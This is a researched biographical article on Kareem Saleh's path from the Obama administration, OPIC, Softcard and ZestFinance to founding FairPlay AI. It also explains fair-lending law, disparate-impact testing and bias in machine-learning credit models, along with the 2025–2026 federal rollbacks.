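# Kareem Saleh: his career from government and fintech to founding FairPlay AI

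## Who Kareem Saleh is and the lending rules his work concerns

Kareem Saleh is an American lawyer who founded FairPlay, also written FairPlay AI, in 2020 and is its chief executive. The company sells software that tests lending algorithms for unequal outcomes between groups of applicants. *Equitable Algorithms* (2021), a staff memorandum of the House Financial Services Committee, lists him as one of five witnesses for a hearing of the committee's AI task force on May 7, 2021. The hearing concerned racial bias in the models that lenders and housing companies use.

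### Career

Most of the list below comes from two speaker biographies, NFHA's *Kareem Saleh*, on the National Fair Housing Alliance's events site, and Fintech Meetup's *Kareem Saleh*, for a 2027 trade conference. Neither includes dates for his positions before 2020.

- Undated: honors degree from the University of Chicago, then or later a law degree from Georgetown University.
- Undated, and with no employer named: work as an attorney.
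- Some time between January 2009 and January 2017, the span of the Obama administration: chief of staff to the State Department's Special Envoy for Climate Change.
- Later in the same administration, undated: senior advisor to the chief executive of the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), the US government's development-finance agency until the end of 2019.
- Undated: executive at Softcard, a mobile-payments company that Google acquired.
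- Undated: executive vice president at ZestFinance, now Zest AI, which sells machine-learning software to lenders.
- 2020 to the present: founder and chief executive of FairPlay.

Most public information about Saleh's career comes from him or his company, through speaker biographies, interviews and company pages. The NFHA and Fintech Meetup biographies overlap so heavily that they are better treated as one account. The NFHA page still has the field labels of a sign-up form, which suggests that Saleh or his staff filled it in. The two biographies differ mostly in emphasis. In the NFHA version he helped direct a $30 billion OPIC portfolio, while in the Fintech Meetup version he oversaw about $3 billion in annual investments. These could both be right, since the first figure covers everything the agency held and the second covers a year's activity, but neither comes from OPIC. The reason Saleh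 gives for his work, that his Egyptian immigrant parents failed to get a small-business loan, also comes only from him. The committee memorandum is the most useful of the few independent documents, though it misprints the year of the hearing in one line and confirms only that he was known as FairPlay's founder by May 2021.

### Underwriting and two kinds of discrimination

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to an applicant, and on what terms, based on the estimated risk of default. In automated underwriting, a model calculates a score from the application and credit file, and the lender approves applicants whose scores meet a cut-off. A machine-learning model learns how the variables relate to one another from past loans, without anyone specifying those relationships in advance.

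Two federal statutes, known as the fair lending laws, limit how a lender may use such a score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers nearly all lending, including loans to businesses. The Fair Housing Act covers housing, including mortgages. Both laws protect people from discrimination based on traits such as race, national origin, religion and sex. People who share one of these traits are called a protected group.

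Stephen Hayes, another witness at the 2021 hearing, is a civil rights lawyer who also advises lenders on testing their models. In *Equitable Algorithms*, Hayes (2021) separated two ways of breaking these laws. Disparate treatment is explicit or intentional, as when a lender demands a higher score from women than from men. Disparate impact requires no intent and can occur even if the lender never considered the trait. For example, a hypothetical bank that refuses every mortgage under $150,000 applies the same rule to everybody, but the rule may shut out far more Black applicants than white ones if Black applicants tend to buy cheaper homes. A three-step test determines whether that is unlawful.

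### The disparate-impact test

The first step is to measure a gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants come to a lender, whose model approves 600 of the white applicants and 420 of the Black applicants. The approval rates are 60% and 42%. Dividing the protected group's rate by the comparison group's rate gives the adverse impact ratio:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

The usual benchmark for this ratio is 0.80, the "four-fifths rule", which comes from employment law. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover hiring and promotion. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's section of the federal code (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a higher rate that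 way.

The word "generally" matters because the guidelines contain exceptions in both directions. A low ratio may mean little when the numbers are small. If a lender had ten applicants from each group and approved six from one and four from the other, the ratio would be 0.67, but one more approval in the second group would raise it to 0.83. A ratio above the benchmark can still count against an employer if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. With 1,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 60% and 50% meet the benchmark at 0.83, yet chance would almost never produce a ten-point gap in samples that large. The 0.70 in the main example fails the benchmark and is far too low to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove a violation, because two steps remain. Lenders who use the benchmark are also applying a rule of thumb written for employment.

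The rule's standing has also weakened in employment law, where it originated. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination. The opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims. The commission has meanwhile sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Its agenda, as summarized by the National Law Review, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the commission does not appear to have issued a final rule by the end of November. Lenders can still compute the ratio whatever happens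 to the guidelines.

At the second step, the lender has to justify the gap. In its 2013 rule on housing discrimination, the Department of Housing and Urban Development set out a framework that shifts this burden to the defendant (HUD, 2026). The practice must actually advance a legitimate interest. For an underwriting model, the obvious interest is predicting default, and a lender can support it with data showing that applicants with worse scores repaid less often. A variable that adds nothing to the prediction is much harder to defend.

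The third step, which Hayes called "key", is to search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or rule that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap. With traditional statistical models, analysts add, drop or swap variables and look for a version that predicts about as well and excludes fewer people from the protected group. With machine learning, a computer can try many combinations of variables and settings, or train a model from the start for both accuracy and a measure of fairness. Hayes thought these searches can work better on machine-learning models than on older ones because there is more to adjust.

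In the same invented example, suppose the search finds a second model that predicts default equally well and approves 550 white and 470 Black applicants. The lender still makes 1,020 loans, but the ratio rises from 0.70 to about 0.85. Under the traditional test, the lender would struggle to explain why it kept the first model.

The main objection to the test is that the lender in this example chose between the models by looking at race, and fifty fewer white applicants get loans as a result. The Mortgage Bankers Association raised a similar objection in 2026 when it sued over a New Jersey rule, arguing that the state is forcing lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A defender of the test would reply that neither model takes race as an input, that the same model is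 applied to every applicant, and that the first model was no more accurate despite its wider gap. This reply is strongest when the two models are equally accurate. It gets weaker as the fairer model costs the lender more money, and the phrase "serves that interest" doesn't specify how much cost is too much.

### How a model that never sees race can produce a gap

A lending model can still produce racial disparities after race is removed from its data, because other variables carry some of the same information. House Financial Services Committee staff gave ZIP codes as an example. ZIP codes look neutral, but American neighborhoods differ sharply in racial make-up, so a model that marks down applicants from certain ZIP codes will mark down more Black applicants. Education data can have the same effect, and the staff noted accusations that some lenders penalized borrowers who had attended historically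 Black colleges. Removing one such variable may not help much, since several weaker ones can together provide similar information.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, measured the effect using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A fairly simple statistical model that excluded sensitive attributes still produced a ratio of 0.67 for a marginalized ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup. The study also compared the models' AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A neural network predicted default better than the simple model, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but was less fair, with a ratio of 0.58.

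Alcarva then tried to repair the models. Reweighing, which changes how much each past loan counts in training, brought the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing, which trains the model to make it harder for a second model to predict an applicant's group from its output, brought the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. These results come from one European lender, and the figures will not transfer to American portfolios. They do suggest that a model with a large gap can have alternatives that narrow it with little loss of accuracy, which is what the third step is meant to find. However, both repairs use group membership during training, so they are more open to the mortgage bankers' objection than swapping variables is.

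### Where the federal rules stand in December 2026

In 2021, Hayes could treat disparate impact as settled law for all credit, but that is no longer so. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", a phrase critics quote in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*. Trump told agencies to give enforcement of such rules a low priority. In section 6 of the order, published as the White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, he gave the agencies that enforce ECOA and the Fair Housing Act 45 days to review pending matters. A president cannot repeal a statute, and *Executive Order on Disparate Impact*, from Hayes's firm Relman Colfax, concluded that the order had no immediate effect on the law but warned that agencies might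 try to change it by regulation.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did so a year later. The bureau writes Regulation B, which implements ECOA and for decades contained an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, it issued a final rule that removed the test and declared that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special purpose credit programs, which lenders use to reach groups with poor access to credit. The bureau adopted its earlier proposal largely unchanged, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The changes took effect on July 21, 2026. Intentional discrimination remains illegal under ECOA.

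Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first on May 27 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so lenders are subject to the new version while the case runs, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on October 29 in the federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced that suit for the plaintiffs' side. The central dispute in the Washington case is whether ECOA bans only intentional discrimination, as the bureau reads it, or Congress allowed broader claims, as the plaintiffs say. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the question to reach the Supreme Court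 and thinks the bureau may well win there, because ECOA lacks the wording on which disparate-impact claims usually rest.

The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four in a Texas housing case, that plaintiffs may bring disparate-impact claims under it. In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its own disparate-impact regulations, with comments due by February 13, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026). HUD does not appear to have completed the deletion, which would not undo the Court's decision. The Fair Housing Act therefore allows disparate-impact claims that, on the CFPB's reading, ECOA does not. The plaintiffs in the first suit point out this difference, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge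 CFPB's Regulation B* (2026). A mortgage lender with the 60% and 42% approval rates of the invented example could still face a disparate-impact suit under federal law, but a plaintiff suing a credit-card issuer with the same rates would first have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA.

States also enforce rules against lending discrimination. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance pledging to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the mortgage bankers want a federal court to strike down. How long such rules will last is uncertain. In the 2025 order, Trump also told the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides state disparate-impact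 laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

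## Development policy, the Obama administration and mobile payments, to 2015

### Education and the German Marshall Fund

Saleh has degrees in Near Eastern history and economics from the University of Chicago. According to his undated author page at The Globalist, an online magazine about world affairs, he was also secretary-general of MUNUC, a model United Nations, from 1998 to 2001. Later biographies list a law degree from Georgetown University that isn't on that page, so he probably finished it after the page was written.

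His earliest known job was at the German Marshall Fund, a Washington foundation that promotes cooperation between the United States and Europe. He was a research associate there and assistant director of its Trade and Poverty Forum, a group of prominent people from rich and poor democracies who tried to build political support for fighting poverty. He later became a program officer and oversaw $5.5 million in trade and development policy grants, according to his author page at The Daily Beast.

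According to the Globalist page, he published on the Airbus-Boeing dispute, in which the United States and the European Union accused each other of illegally subsidizing their aircraft makers, and on ethnic interest groups that lobby Congress. He was also editing a forum report on how to win public support for finishing the Doha Round, the world trade talks that began in 2001. The page lists the work without titles or dates, and the texts have not been found, so his arguments are unknown.

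Saleh's work at the fund addressed poverty through trade policy and grants, and the descriptions of it don't mention deciding who gets a loan. This fits poorly with a recent biography in which the Financial Health Network, a nonprofit concerned with consumers' finances, says he has worked on financial inclusion and hard-to-score borrowers for "his entire career".

### Legal practice and the 2008 campaign

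The Daily Beast page describes Saleh as a "financial services lawyer and policy entrepreneur". Neither that page nor his other biographies name a firm or any clients.

In 2008 Saleh worked on economic policy for the Obama-Biden campaign and then joined the transition team. He also helped shape its plans for the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank during the financial crisis, according to his first-person biography at FF News, a financial technology outlet. The Daily Beast page mentions the campaign and the transition but no government job, so it probably dates from soon after January 2009. If so, Saleh was practicing law then and didn't go straight from the transition to the State Department.

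### The climate envoy's office

Secretary of State Hillary Clinton named Todd Stern as Special Envoy for Climate Change on January 26, 2009. Stern was the administration's chief climate negotiator, according to the U.S. State Department's *Welcome to the Office of the Special Envoy for Climate Change*. His office worked through the UN climate talks, a smaller forum of major economies, and direct talks with individual governments. He held the post until April 2016, according to the Brookings Institution's *Todd Stern*.

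Saleh says he was Stern's chief of staff, but no official record of him in the job has turned up. The participant list from the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, shows Peter Ogden as the office's chief of staff at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. Ogden still had the title a year later in Cancún, where the UNFCCC (2010) list of the American delegation does not include Saleh. Saleh therefore most likely started after December 2010. He could have held the post for a few months in 2009, before Ogden, but the Daily Beast page makes that unlikely. The participant lists for later conferences, which have not been checked, might narrow the dates further.

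### OPIC and how it shared risk

Saleh consistently places his time at OPIC after the State Department. The move was natural because the agency was putting far more money into clean energy abroad. Its renewable-energy commitments rose from under $10 million in 2008 to $1.1 billion in 2012, according to *The Overseas Private Investment Corporation*, a presentation by the agency's general counsel (De Amicis, 2013). Elizabeth Littlefield led the agency from 2010 to 2017, according to DAI's *Elizabeth Littlefield*, so she was presumably the chief executive Saleh advised.

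OPIC encouraged American companies to invest in developing countries, where the risks often put off private banks and insurers. Akhtar (2013), in *The Overseas Private Investment Corporation*, a background report for Congress, describes its main products:

- **Direct loans.** OPIC lent money itself to ventures that involved smaller American businesses, usually between $350,000 and $50 million. De Amicis gives the example of a $6 million loan to Haiti 360, which made concrete for rebuilding after the 2010 earthquake.
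- **Loan guarantees.** For larger projects, a bank or other lender put up the money and OPIC promised to cover the debt if the borrower defaulted. Guarantees typically went up to $250 million.
- **Political-risk insurance.** OPIC compensated investors if a foreign government seized their project, if war or civil unrest damaged it, or if new currency restrictions stopped them from taking their earnings out.
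- **Investment funds.** OPIC lent to private funds that bought stakes in companies in developing countries, in most cases supplying up to a third of a fund's capital.

OPIC's insurance covered only some of the risks of investing abroad. If a foreign government confiscated an American company's water-treatment plant, for example, OPIC paid, though the company normally had to bear 10% of the risk itself. The company took the loss if the local currency lost half its value or too few customers paid their bills. Expropriation cover also excluded losses from lawful regulation, and it applied only when the investor had lost its rights for at least six months.

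The US government backed OPIC's guarantees and insurance. Congress set the agency's spending limits each year, but OPIC funded that spending from its own fees, premiums and interest. Guarantees and insurance both shift part of a risk from a private lender or investor to someone better able to bear it, and Saleh later adapted this idea in a proposal for American lenders.

OPIC also did underwriting, though it was very different from the automated scoring that FairPlay tests. Its staff examined each project separately, including the contracts, the backers' finances and the country's politics, and hired outside engineers and lawyers when needed. They also assessed labor rights and environmental damage. An adviser there could learn a lot about lending where ordinary banks won't lend, but much less about models that sort thousands of consumers by their credit files.

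### Was OPIC's portfolio $30 billion?

Saleh's biography from the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, a nonprofit that works on financial regulation, says, as NFHA's does, that he helped direct a $30 billion portfolio. No published figure for OPIC's portfolio in the Obama years is that high.

De Amicis put OPIC's exposure, its total commitments in loans, guarantees, insurance and funds, at $16.4 billion on September 30, 2012. OPIC gave a rounded $16 billion on its website in early 2013, and OPIC (2014) used $16.5 billion in a presentation that November. Littlefield's witness biography for the U.S. House of Representatives (2015) lists $18 billion in May 2015. Two later biographies of her list $23 billion (DAI) and $24 billion (Nicholas Institute for Environmental Policy Solutions, *Elizabeth Littlefield*), but neither gives a year for its figure.

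The $30 billion figure most likely comes from OPIC's legal ceiling. In 2012 the agency could take on up to $29 billion of exposure and was using 57% of it. Someone may have rounded the ceiling up to $30 billion, though this is a guess. Saleh's own FF News biography gives $18 billion, which matches the 2015 figure and is the better number to use.

His biographies also differ on how much his teams invested. FF News says he oversaw teams that invested $3.5 billion in project-finance deals, but doesn't specify a period. The Financial Health Network says he oversaw more than $3 billion a year. OPIC as a whole made $3.6 billion in new commitments in the 2012 fiscal year, including insurance and investment funds, so $3 billion a year would have been most of its business. Yet according to the Alliance for Innovative Regulation biography, he was responsible for teams in only three regions, Europe,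 Latin America and the Middle East. Those regions, with North Africa included, accounted for about $8.3 billion of OPIC's exposure in September 2012, roughly half the total. The $3.5 billion is plausible if it covers his whole time at the agency. The annual figure is hard to reconcile with the three regions unless their share of new business was much larger than their share of the portfolio.

"Oversaw" may also overstate Saleh's authority. According to De Amicis, a vice president could approve loans of up to $20 million, the investment committee and the chief executive handled those from $20 million to $50 million, and larger loans went to the board. A senior advisor had no formal role in these approvals, so Saleh would have influenced deals through the chief executive he worked for.

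### Softcard

AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon announced their mobile-payments venture, Isis, in November 2010. Customers added a payment card to an app and paid by holding the phone against a store's terminal, which read the card details over a short-range radio link. The details were stored on a secure chip in the phone's SIM card, which the phone companies controlled. The venture renamed itself Softcard in 2014 to avoid association with the militant group ISIS.

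A payment app of this kind needs banks to let customers load their cards, shops to have terminals that can read them, and manufacturers to build phones with the right hardware. Saleh's job was reportedly to make deals with such companies. In the FF News biography, he names Coca-Cola, American Express and Samsung among the companies he negotiated partnerships and software agreements with. These three would fit the venture's needs, but no independent account of his part in the deals has turned up.

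In February 2015, Google announced that it was buying some of the technology and intellectual property of Softcard, which had failed to catch on. The three phone companies agreed to put Google's competing wallet on their Android phones, and Softcard closed its own service at the end of March. Saleh's biographies describe Softcard as a company that Google acquired, which is a generous summary of the deal.

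### Which came first, government or Softcard?

Saleh has given two different orders for these jobs. His FF News biography puts the State Department first, followed by OPIC, Softcard and ZestFinance, and the other written biographies that mention all four give the same order. In a 2022 Kruze Consulting podcast interview, *Kareem Saleh, co-founder of FairPlay AI, discusses the origin of the company*, he said he spent "a few years" at Isis and then "several years" in the Obama administration before moving to venture-backed companies in Silicon Valley.

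The known dates allow either order. If he was in government first, he had to fit three jobs into the little over four years between December 2010, when Ogden was still chief of staff, and March 2015, when Softcard closed. That is possible but tight if he spent several years in government and a few at Softcard. The interview version fits the dates more easily, since he could have joined Isis when it started and then stayed in government as late as January 2017.

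The $18 billion figure also weakly supports the interview. OPIC was still using $16.5 billion in a November 2014 presentation, and the $18 billion figure appears in a document from May 2015, after Softcard had closed. But the presentation reused some other figures from 2012, so its portfolio total may also have been old. Saleh could also have looked up a more recent total when he wrote the biography.

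The written version, however, states the sequence explicitly, and he presumably had time to check it. In the interview he was briefly summing up his career from memory and may not have meant to put everything in order. For example, he mentioned working in Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe before he mentioned Isis, although that work best fits his job at OPIC. The written order therefore seems somewhat more likely, but the question remains open until a dated record of any of the three jobs turns up.

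### Did he help negotiate the Paris Agreement?

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement, under which nearly every country sets and reports on its own climate targets, in December 2015. The talks that produced it began in 2011 at a conference in Durban, South Africa. Before Durban, negotiators had been working on two tracks that many governments had hoped would lead to a binding deal in Copenhagen in 2009, according to C2ES's *COP17 Summary* (2011).

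If Saleh went from government to Softcard, he left the State Department well before the Paris Agreement was adopted, and his entire time at OPIC came in between. He could still have worked on the early rounds of the Paris talks, unless he left before Durban, in which case he worked only on earlier negotiations. If he worked at Softcard first, he could have been in Stern's office in December 2015, but he would then have had only about thirteen months at OPIC before the administration ended. He therefore probably left before the final negotiations.

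The size of the team is also uncertain. Saleh puts it at 50 people, which is plausible if he counted negotiators from outside the envoy's office. The 2010 delegation included seven people listed under the envoy or his office, including Stern, and eleven from the State Department's Office of Global Change, which had its own director, Trigg Talley. Conference lists leave out staff who stayed at home, so neither number shows how large the offices were. But Talley's office helped finalize the Paris Agreement, according to E&E News' *Climate diplomat who began under Clinton leaves State Department*, so the American team extended beyond the envoy's staff.

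The biographies also differ on Saleh's role. The Alliance for Innovative Regulation and Financial Health Network versions say he helped manage the team, while the FF News version says he "managed" it. The first wording is easier to defend for a chief of staff, since Stern led the American effort and some of the negotiators worked under another director.

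## ZestFinance and the founding of FairPlay, to 2020

### From lender to software company

Saleh's last known employer before FairPlay was ZestFinance, a Los Angeles company that used machine learning to decide who should get a loan. Its founder was Douglas Merrill, formerly Google's chief information officer. Bank Innovation's *After 5 Years in Subprime, ZestFinance Elbows In to Near-Prime Personal Loans* (2015) dates the founding to 2009, while Fortune's *10 Questions* (2014) dates it to 2010. Merrill believed that many people with low credit scores were good borrowers whose credit files were incomplete or wrong.

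ZestFinance made loans at first because Douglas Merrill wanted to prove that its models worked. In *Podcast 192* (Renton, 2019), he explained that he didn't plan to lend for long because lending takes a great deal of capital, which banks get far more cheaply. The company was already licensing its software when it launched a new line of loans in 2015. By early 2017 it had a software platform called ZAML, according to Fintech Nexus' *Zest Finance Offering Alternative Credit Underwriting Technology* (2017). Its later customers included the card company Discover. A Los Angeles Business Journal article, apparently from 2021, reported that the company had left subprime lending more than two years earlier.

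By then ZestFinance was in court over its work with another lender. BlueChip Financial, which belonged to a Native American tribe in North Dakota, made short-term loans under the name Spotloan. Borrowers alleged that some loans had interest rates as high as 460%, according to Top Class Actions (2020). In the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2020), ZestFinance agreed to pay $18 million and BlueChip $500,000 to settle the claims of about 366,000 people who had borrowed between January 2012 and October 2018. The defendants, the two companies and Douglas Merrill, all denied wrongdoing. Saleh was not a defendant, and no available source connects him with those loans. Merrill left ZestFinance in December 2019, and around the same time the company began doing business as Zest AI.

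### How its models differed from a scorecard

Traditional credit scores usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up a fixed number of facts about the applicant:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of default, each x is a fact such as the number of late payments, and each b is that fact's weight, estimated from past loans. In the basic version, a late payment changes the total by the same amount whatever else is in the file. Anyone with the formula can read the weights and see what counted against an applicant. Douglas Merrill complained that the method fails unpredictably when some facts are missing or wrong.

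ZestFinance used many more variables than traditional banks. Fortune reported in 2015 that a traditional bank used 10 to 15 pieces of data, while ZestFinance used tens of thousands. Bank Innovation put the traditional number at 25 to 50. In 2019, Douglas Merrill said ZestFinance used 500 variables, compared with 20 at a traditional bank. The largest numbers probably count raw data, and the smaller ones the variables in a finished model.

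With 500 variables, each one has little influence, so a single error in a credit file does less damage. The model can also use very weak clues. ZestFinance found early on that applicants who typed their names entirely in capitals were substantially riskier, though Douglas Merrill admitted that he didn't know why. If an unexplained clue like this turns out to track age or national origin, the lender will struggle to justify using it under the fair lending laws.

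Unlike simple scorecards, machine-learning models also pick up interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recent job change lowers an applicant's score by 10 points and a recent house move also lowers it by 10, but the two together lower it by 60. A simple scorecard would subtract only 20 points for the two, while a machine-learning model could learn the larger penalty from past loans.

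US lenders must give a refused applicant the main reasons, and interactions between variables make those reasons hard to identify. If the 60-point penalty in this example causes a refusal, the lender has to divide it between the job change and the house move. Counting the job change first assigns it 10 points and leaves 50 for the move, and counting the move first reverses the numbers. One fair way to divide the penalty is to average over both orders, which gives 30 points each. But 500 variables have 500 factorial possible orders, which Douglas Merrill pointed out is far more than the number of atoms in the universe, so software has to estimate the average. Changing one variable at a time and watching the score is a crude shortcut that can miss the combinations that made the model useful.

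ZestFinance sold tools for this problem, and its next chief executive, Mike de Vere, told Fortune (2020) that the company had "broken the black box". Lenders were still cautious. FinRegLab (2021), a nonprofit research group, found that banks and other lenders were using machine learning for credit decisions but had adopted it more slowly there than in other areas of finance.

### Saleh's job at ZestFinance

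Saleh was an executive vice president and, according to his NFHA biography, led business development. According to his FF News biography, he was also in charge of bringing the underwriting software to market and negotiated licensing, partnership and financing deals with large companies and credit bureaus.

The only start date found is March 2018, from Comparably, a website where employees rate their companies. It is a weak source, and the date could mark a promotion. If the date is right, the order in Saleh's written biographies, which put Softcard after his time in government, would leave three years unexplained, because Softcard closed in March 2015. If he worked in government after Softcard, he could have stayed until January 2017, and the gap would be little more than a year.

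Saleh also placed Softcard before his government work in two LendIt Fintech interviews, *PitchIt Fintech Startups Podcast No. 27* (2021) and *Fintech One-on-One Podcast 364* (2022). In each, as in his Kruze Consulting interview, he described a few years at the payments company and "then" several years in government. A slip of memory is less plausible across three interviews than in one, so the evidence slightly favors Softcard first, though a dated employment record could easily overturn that.

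The date he left Zest AI is also unknown. The company laid off 15% of its staff in March 2020, but it is unclear whether he still worked there at the time.

### The $100 million loan business

In the FF News biography, Saleh says he was "a senior member of the team" that managed ZestFinance's $100 million installment-loan business, presumably Basix, which the company launched in July 2015. Basix lent $3,000 to $5,000 for up to three years at annual rates of 26% to 36%, according to American Banker's *ZestFinance Adds New Loan Product for Subprime Consumers*. Borrowers had credit scores of 620 to 700, just below what many banks wanted, and the average loan was $4,000, according to Fintech Nexus' *ZestFinance Announces $150 Million Financing Round With Fortress Investment Group*. A three-year loan of that size would cost roughly $1,800 in interest at the lowest rate and $2,600 at the highest.

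The $100 million size Saleh gives for the business is plausible. It would mean about 25,000 loans of average size. By October 2015, ZestFinance had made only a few thousand Basix loans, worth perhaps $10 million to $20 million at the average size. But it had just borrowed $150 million from Fortress, an investment firm, to make more, according to American Banker's *ZestFinance Secures $150M in Debt Financing*. Saleh doesn't specify whether his figure is the total lent or the amount outstanding at one time.

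Saleh's claim that the business "achieved default and customer acquisition rates that were half the industry average" is harder to assess, because no independent figures for Basix's defaults or marketing costs have turned up. By acquisition rates he probably means the cost of acquiring each customer, since a low rate of acquisition would normally be bad. The closest match is a remark by Douglas Merrill, who told American Banker in July 2015 that defaults had been half those of the company's "nearest neighbor". Merrill was speaking before Basix had any record, and was comparing earlier subprime loans with those of a single competitor. Saleh may have had later data, or Merrill's claim about the earlier loans may have been mistakenly applied to Basix.

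The March 2018 start date doesn't fit well with this part of his biography. Basix was almost three years old by then, and a year later Douglas Merrill said ZestFinance had given up lending. Either Saleh helped manage the loans only near the end, or he joined the company earlier than Comparably indicates.

### His criticism of lenders and their advisers

Saleh says he saw during his career how some of the world's most prestigious financial institutions made lending decisions, and that their methods were surprisingly primitive. In the 2021 interview with LendIt Fintech, he mentioned "models built in Excel". He also says the models produced worse results for women and people of color. He said this of "a lot" of them in the 2021 interview, "all" of them in the Kruze Consulting interview of February 2022, and "almost all" of them in the 2022 LendIt Fintech interview. He blames limits in data and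 mathematics and doesn't accuse the people who built the models of bad faith.

In both LendIt Fintech interviews, Saleh credits these insights to his time in government. This is odd because OPIC's work had little to do with scoring American consumers. He seems more likely to have gained them at ZestFinance, which sold underwriting software to lenders.

Douglas Merrill described the same market more mildly. He said in 2019 that many institutions still relied on regression models and that some just used a credit bureau's score. But he said almost every bank had someone researching machine learning, and he called the existing models at Synchrony, a large card issuer, "amazingly good". Synchrony was a client, so Merrill had reason to flatter it, while Saleh had reason to stress the industry's failings because he was selling an alternative.

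Saleh has asked how discrimination in lending can be everywhere if it is illegal. In the Kruze Consulting interview, he blamed what he jokingly called the "fair lending industrial complex", the consultancies and law firms that, he says, lenders pay to justify disparities instead of reducing them. FairPlay made the same case in a 2021 slide presentation, where it said that a fair-lending analysis took months and that an average engagement cost $15,000 a month.

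Other accounts of how lenders tested their models support part of this. ZestFinance launched a fairness product called ZAML Fair in 2019. According to Mortgage Professional America, the company said at the time that lenders removed bias by "simply tossing out offending credit signals", which made their models less accurate. Zest AI's *Automating the search for the fairest model* adds that lenders then put the variables back for business reasons, so little changed. Saleh (2021) told Congress that compliance began with people reviewing variables one by one, and made the sound technical point that nobody can spot the complex interactions where bias is often hidden.

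However, these accounts all come from companies selling a replacement, and they describe lenders who tried to reduce disparities and did it badly, rather than lenders who paid lawyers to defend the disparities. In 2021, Stephen Hayes, whose law firm does this kind of work, described searches for fairer models, which suggests that some advisers did look for improvements. None of these sources measured how many lenders searched seriously and how many only prepared a defense, so Saleh's charge may be true of part of the industry, but he has not shown that it is true of all of it.

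### The founding of FairPlay

Saleh traces his interest in credit to his parents, who came to Chicago from North Africa and wanted to start a small business. They had graduate degrees and spoke fluent English, he told Kruze Consulting, but no bank would lend to them. His mother took a job at a chemical plant to save the money, and when he was four an accident there put her in the hospital. His accounts agree on the central story but variously date his parents' arrival to the early 1970s, the mid-1970s and the winter of 1977. He doesn't say what reasons the banks gave. New immigrants often have little credit history, so the banks could have refused them with or without discriminating.

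The business idea came much later. In the 2022 interview with LendIt Fintech, Saleh said that he and his colleagues had been reading academic work on making algorithms fairer, largely from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. About four years earlier, they had persuaded a large mortgage lender to try these methods. The test suggested the lender could have approved around 10% more Black applicants without taking on more risk. Saleh was surprised that "virtually nobody" in finance was using the methods.

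The test took place four years before that interview, in 2018, so it was probably done at ZestFinance. The company launched ZAML Fair after trials with "a leading national mortgage lender", according to Payments NEXT, and claimed the product would close 40% of the gap in approvals between Black and white borrowers. The two results are also similar in size. In the same interview, Saleh said Black mortgage applicants were approved at about 75% of the white rate. Closing 40% of that gap would bring them to 85%, or about 13% more approvals. If this was the same test, FairPlay grew out of a product that its founders' former employer was already selling.

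Saleh had been "toying with this idea for a while", he told Kruze Consulting, when the protests over the murder of George Floyd prompted him to act on it. In June 2020 he began asking what he could do about systemic bias. He talked it over with John Merrill, a longtime friend and collaborator, and they began the work that became FairPlay, building early versions of AI underwriting products.

Saleh later told the story differently in an undated interview with JPMorganChase, an investor in FairPlay. He described the mortgage test as the "aha" moment and its beneficiaries as "low-income consumers", and he didn't mention the protests. The two versions are compatible, since the test could have given him the idea and the protests could have prompted him to act on it.

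John Merrill brought the technical experience. He has a doctorate in mathematics and spent ten years at Microsoft, where he worked on virtual assistants including Clippy, and five at Google, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *John Merrill*. He then became ZestFinance's principal scientist. Merrill, but not Saleh, is one of the seven inventors on a ZestFinance patent for training fairer models, Kamkar, Van Veen and colleagues (2021), *Systems and methods for model fairness*. ZestFinance first filed for the patent in March 2019, more than a year before the protests.

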